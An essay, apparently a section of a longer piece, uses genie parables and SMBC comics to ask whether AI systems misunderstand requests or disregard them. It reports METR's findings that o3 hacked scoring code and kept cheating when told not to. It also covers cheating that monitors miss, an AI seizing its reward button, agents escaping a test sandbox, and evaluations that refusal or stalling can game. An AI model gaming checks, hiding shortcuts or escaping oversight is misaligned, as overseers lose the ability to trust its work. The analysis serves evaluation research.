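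It is hard to tell whether SMBC's genies are spiteful or just obtuse. The joke about the one who rewrites hydrogen works either way.

Some of the comic's robots are hostile even without a badly worded rule. In a strip from March 2015, transcribed in SMBC Wiki's *Robot-horror*, robots tell horror stories about losing their ability to empathize with all life in the universe. Humans have horror stories in which everyone becomes a robot and works in unison. The bonus panel reads "Note to self: Kill them all."

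In Anthony Boucher's short story "Nellthu", which one of the splork commenters recalled, a wish turns out well by contrast. A woman uses her third wish to make a demon fall permanently and unselfishly in love with her. The demon then makes her beautiful, rich and talented because it wants her to be happy. The demon is now close to the kind of genie that Yudkowsky considers safe, but her one-sentence wish works only because the demon already knows what loving someone involves.

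## Whether real AI systems are literal-minded

The language models behind AI chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they already know a good deal about what people mean, like the demon in "Nellthu". A machine that responds to "make us happy" by enslaving everyone to Felix therefore looks like an outdated picture of AI.

Today's language models usually fill in the unstated parts of a request correctly, as people do. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores gave an example of a literal-minded answer in their 1987 book on AI. Somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, hears "yes", can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) uses the exchange to show that nobody can list every caveat in a request, so the listener has to fill in the rest. A friend asked to fetch a coffee, for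 example, doesn't snatch a stranger's cup.

### A machine that can judge outcomes

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) used this observation to argue against Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He was writing about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He begins by insisting that he is not accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand human values, and his argument is easy to misread without that warning.

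According to Barnett, instructions can fail in two ways. Either they don't capture what you want, or they do and the person given them doesn't want to obey. He thinks MIRI expected both problems to be hard for AI, and that the first has turned out easier than MIRI expected.

Solving the first problem means producing a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards. A maximizer could safely use this function as the U in the expected utility formula. A machine that understands human values doesn't provide such a function just by understanding them, because it might lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4 gave reasonable answers when people asked it ethical questions. Barnett expected that people could soon describe or show an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and use its answers as the function.

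In the story of the burning building, such a model could be used instead of measuring the mother's distance from the centre. It would give the gas explosion a very low score, even if the user had never thought about explosions. Barnett asks only that the model judge about as well as an ordinary person. The wishes essay seems to set the same standard, since it says the user's own brain contains all the judgements a safe wish would need.

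Barnett has decent evidence that MIRI expected it to be difficult to get AI to understand what people mean. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous, too late for the skill to help. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT-4's command of language to arrive so early.

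Barnett acknowledges that none of this shows that GPT-4 cares about human values. He concludes that those values are too complex to write down by hand, but that their complexity is little evidence of whether a machine that learns them will be hard to align.

### Yudkowsky's later note

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the wishes essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the essay's point was that human values are complicated, which matters because somebody has to get an AI to want everything they include, and that whether the AI could understand them was a separate question. He also denied that the example was about AI, since otherwise "the central example would have used an AI!"

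MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, supports the main part of this. In it, MIRI warned that a system smart enough to work out its makers' intentions might still not pursue them. Similarly, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't start to find contraceptives abhorrent. They go on wanting what they wanted before. So Yudkowsky did not invent the distinction between understanding and wanting as an excuse after language models had surprised him.

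The claim that the essay wasn't about AI is much harder to accept. One reader replied that the genie plainly stood for an imagined AI, and that Yudkowsky was capable of writing parables in 2007. In *Lost Purposes*, an essay from that November, Yudkowsky linked to the wishes essay while describing people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI". The reader agreed that nobody should conclude from the Outcome Pump that an AI will be stupid. That conclusion would mistake a detail of the parable for its point.

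The note doesn't answer Barnett, because he had already disowned the view it rejects. The two came closer to their real disagreement in the comments. Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect judge of outcomes would not be enough, because nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's goals. Something physical has to deliver the verdict, perhaps a person pressing a button. A capable AI might discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, works just as well.

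Barnett thought this too pessimistic. He said the judge could nearly always stay in control, because checking work tends to be easier than doing it and people can use other AI tools to help them check. Yudkowsky answered that the essay made only the narrow point that precise physical conditions, such as distance from a building, can't express what people want, and Barnett didn't dispute that point.

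Another reader expected the old genie problem to return as machines become more powerful, because a stronger optimizer needs a more exact objective. The Outcome Pump had the same problem. A language model judges outcomes far better than a tape measure does, but it has to be right about the strange outcomes a powerful system would search out, and Barnett's evidence from 2023 was about the ones people usually ask about.

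### The robot that can't fold laundry

In some of SMBC's newer jokes, the machine understands people well enough. The strip of 12 June 2026 is about Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do well at mathematics and chess but struggle with perception and movement, which people find easy. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over a very long time, so they feel effortless to us even though they are complicated.

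According to Perfect for Roquefort Cheese's *the jig is up* (2026), the single-panel strip has a different explanation, which is that the AI is like a bright adolescent who has decided to avoid chores. Readers of Language Log's *More on Moravec's Paradox* (2026) understood it similarly. One explained that a man makes an innocent-sounding comment and a woman sees at once what it implies, because she has known so many men who pretend to be bad at housework until their partners stop asking. Another remembered a college flatmate who claimed not to know how to wash dishes. In the hovertext, "all those inept AI laundry-folding videos became hilarious" after this realization. At least one reader didn't get the joke.

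Felix's computer is obedient and has a questionable goal, whereas this machine knows exactly what the woman wants and would rather not do it. Malicious compliance, the subject of the hovertext on Weinersmith's "Prompt", also depends on understanding, since obeying an order to spite someone requires some idea of what they meant.

The laundry joke is probably wrong about robots, but it depends on the real difficulty of telling a machine that can't do a task from one that won't. Both may fold a shirt equally badly, so somebody has to change the conditions and see whether the folding improves.

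### From the boat race to o3

The best-known early case of specification gaming looks like plain ignorance. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points. The agent never finished the race. It circled a spot where targets kept reappearing and hit them repeatedly.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, attributes such cases to limited ability in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The boat's agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the race to go, so it could not have known it was cheating. METR found something different in the language models of 2025.

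METR gave models tasks in software development and AI research, after checking with human testers that the instructions were clear. One task was to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's output with the correct answer and timed the program. OpenAI's model o3 wrote a program that searched for the answer the scoring code had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. The program appeared almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any answer would match the right one.

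How often the models cheated depended heavily on the tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's two sets of tasks, and in about 30% of runs on the other, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, METR eventually found cheating in every run. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get round and perhaps gave it the idea of cheating. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model differed. METR had seen similar behaviour in o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

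METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Barnett can point out that the model judged the outcome correctly and said so when asked, but Yudkowsky can reply that this judgement had not stopped it from cheating.

The answer is weaker evidence about what went on during the task, because a model might recognize a cheat only when asked about it. OpenAI helped METR investigate this by running METR's cheating detector over the private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and sharing the highest-scoring examples. The flagged reasoning closely matched the strategies that o3 described openly in its output. So the model had planned its shortcuts, though planning a shortcut doesn't necessarily mean thinking "the user wouldn't want this".

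### Clearer instructions

If o3 was misunderstanding its instructions, clearer ones should have reduced the cheating. METR added different instructions to the prompt for another task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most runs still contained such a plan. This is the hardest evidence in METR's report to explain as a misunderstanding, because "don't cheat" is hardly ambiguous.

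METR also presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%, but even the low end is bad. METR concedes that the scenario was somewhat contrived, that this was probably obvious to the model, and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. It might also treat an evaluation as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. Human testers could earn more money for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. A few started their clocks late.

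Other researchers got a similar ranking of models. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models in four scenarios, one adapted from METR's RE-Bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five, as the judge. o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4, the newest Anthropic model tested, cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models don't always cheat more.

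Some cases are still ambiguous. On certain tasks, o3 reliably said that its shortcut matched the user's intention, which may have been an honest mistake. On a programming contest task, it often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, apparently intending to cheat but mistaken about the file. METR excluded from its count one task that allowed only a few operations. Models often used forbidden ones, and METR couldn't tell whether they were breaking the rule to score better or had forgotten it. Reminding the model of the rule just before it acts would help to distinguish the two, since a model that had only forgotten the rule should then follow it. Removing the benefit of breaking the rule would also help, because a model that had forgotten the rule would still break it.

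This kind of disregard can arise without the malice of a jackass genie. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high reward in training, and cheating sometimes earns one. METR's evaluations gave o3 no reward, so METR thinks the model was probably carrying over a habit from its training. Like the boat, o3 was literal-minded in the sense that it acted on a measured quantity instead of on what someone meant, even though it could explain the difference between the two.

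METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor can't see. It cites an OpenAI finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheat in cleverer ways that are harder to detect. A model that hides its shortcuts is also harder to distinguish from one that has misunderstood the task.

### Two kinds of genie

Schneier and Raghavan want to measure this behaviour in the AI agents that people now trust with their inboxes and bank accounts. Their "Genie coefficient" would cover two kinds of failure. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, misreads the request, for example by buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. A golem genie gets the user what they wanted but causes harm in the process, for example by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight.

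The golem's behavior falls between misunderstanding and disregard. It knows that the user wants a seat, but the user never mentioned hacking. It may not realize that the user would object, or it may realize this and carry on anyway. Schneier and Raghavan would judge it by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but a designer who wants to fix the golem also needs to ask, as METR does, whether it knew the user would object.

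Their tests would put agents in walled-off copies of real systems, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that no one could complete honestly. One reader of Schneier's blog compared this to testing a gun safe by leaving it on the floor with a loaded gun inside and a curious toddler in the room. OpenAI had admitted that same week that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another reader doubted that tests would reveal much, because AI systems can detect them or soon will.

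The tests would also have to check that the model does the work. Otherwise it could earn a perfect score by stalling, refusing, or asking endless questions, and the robot that can't fold laundry would also score well.
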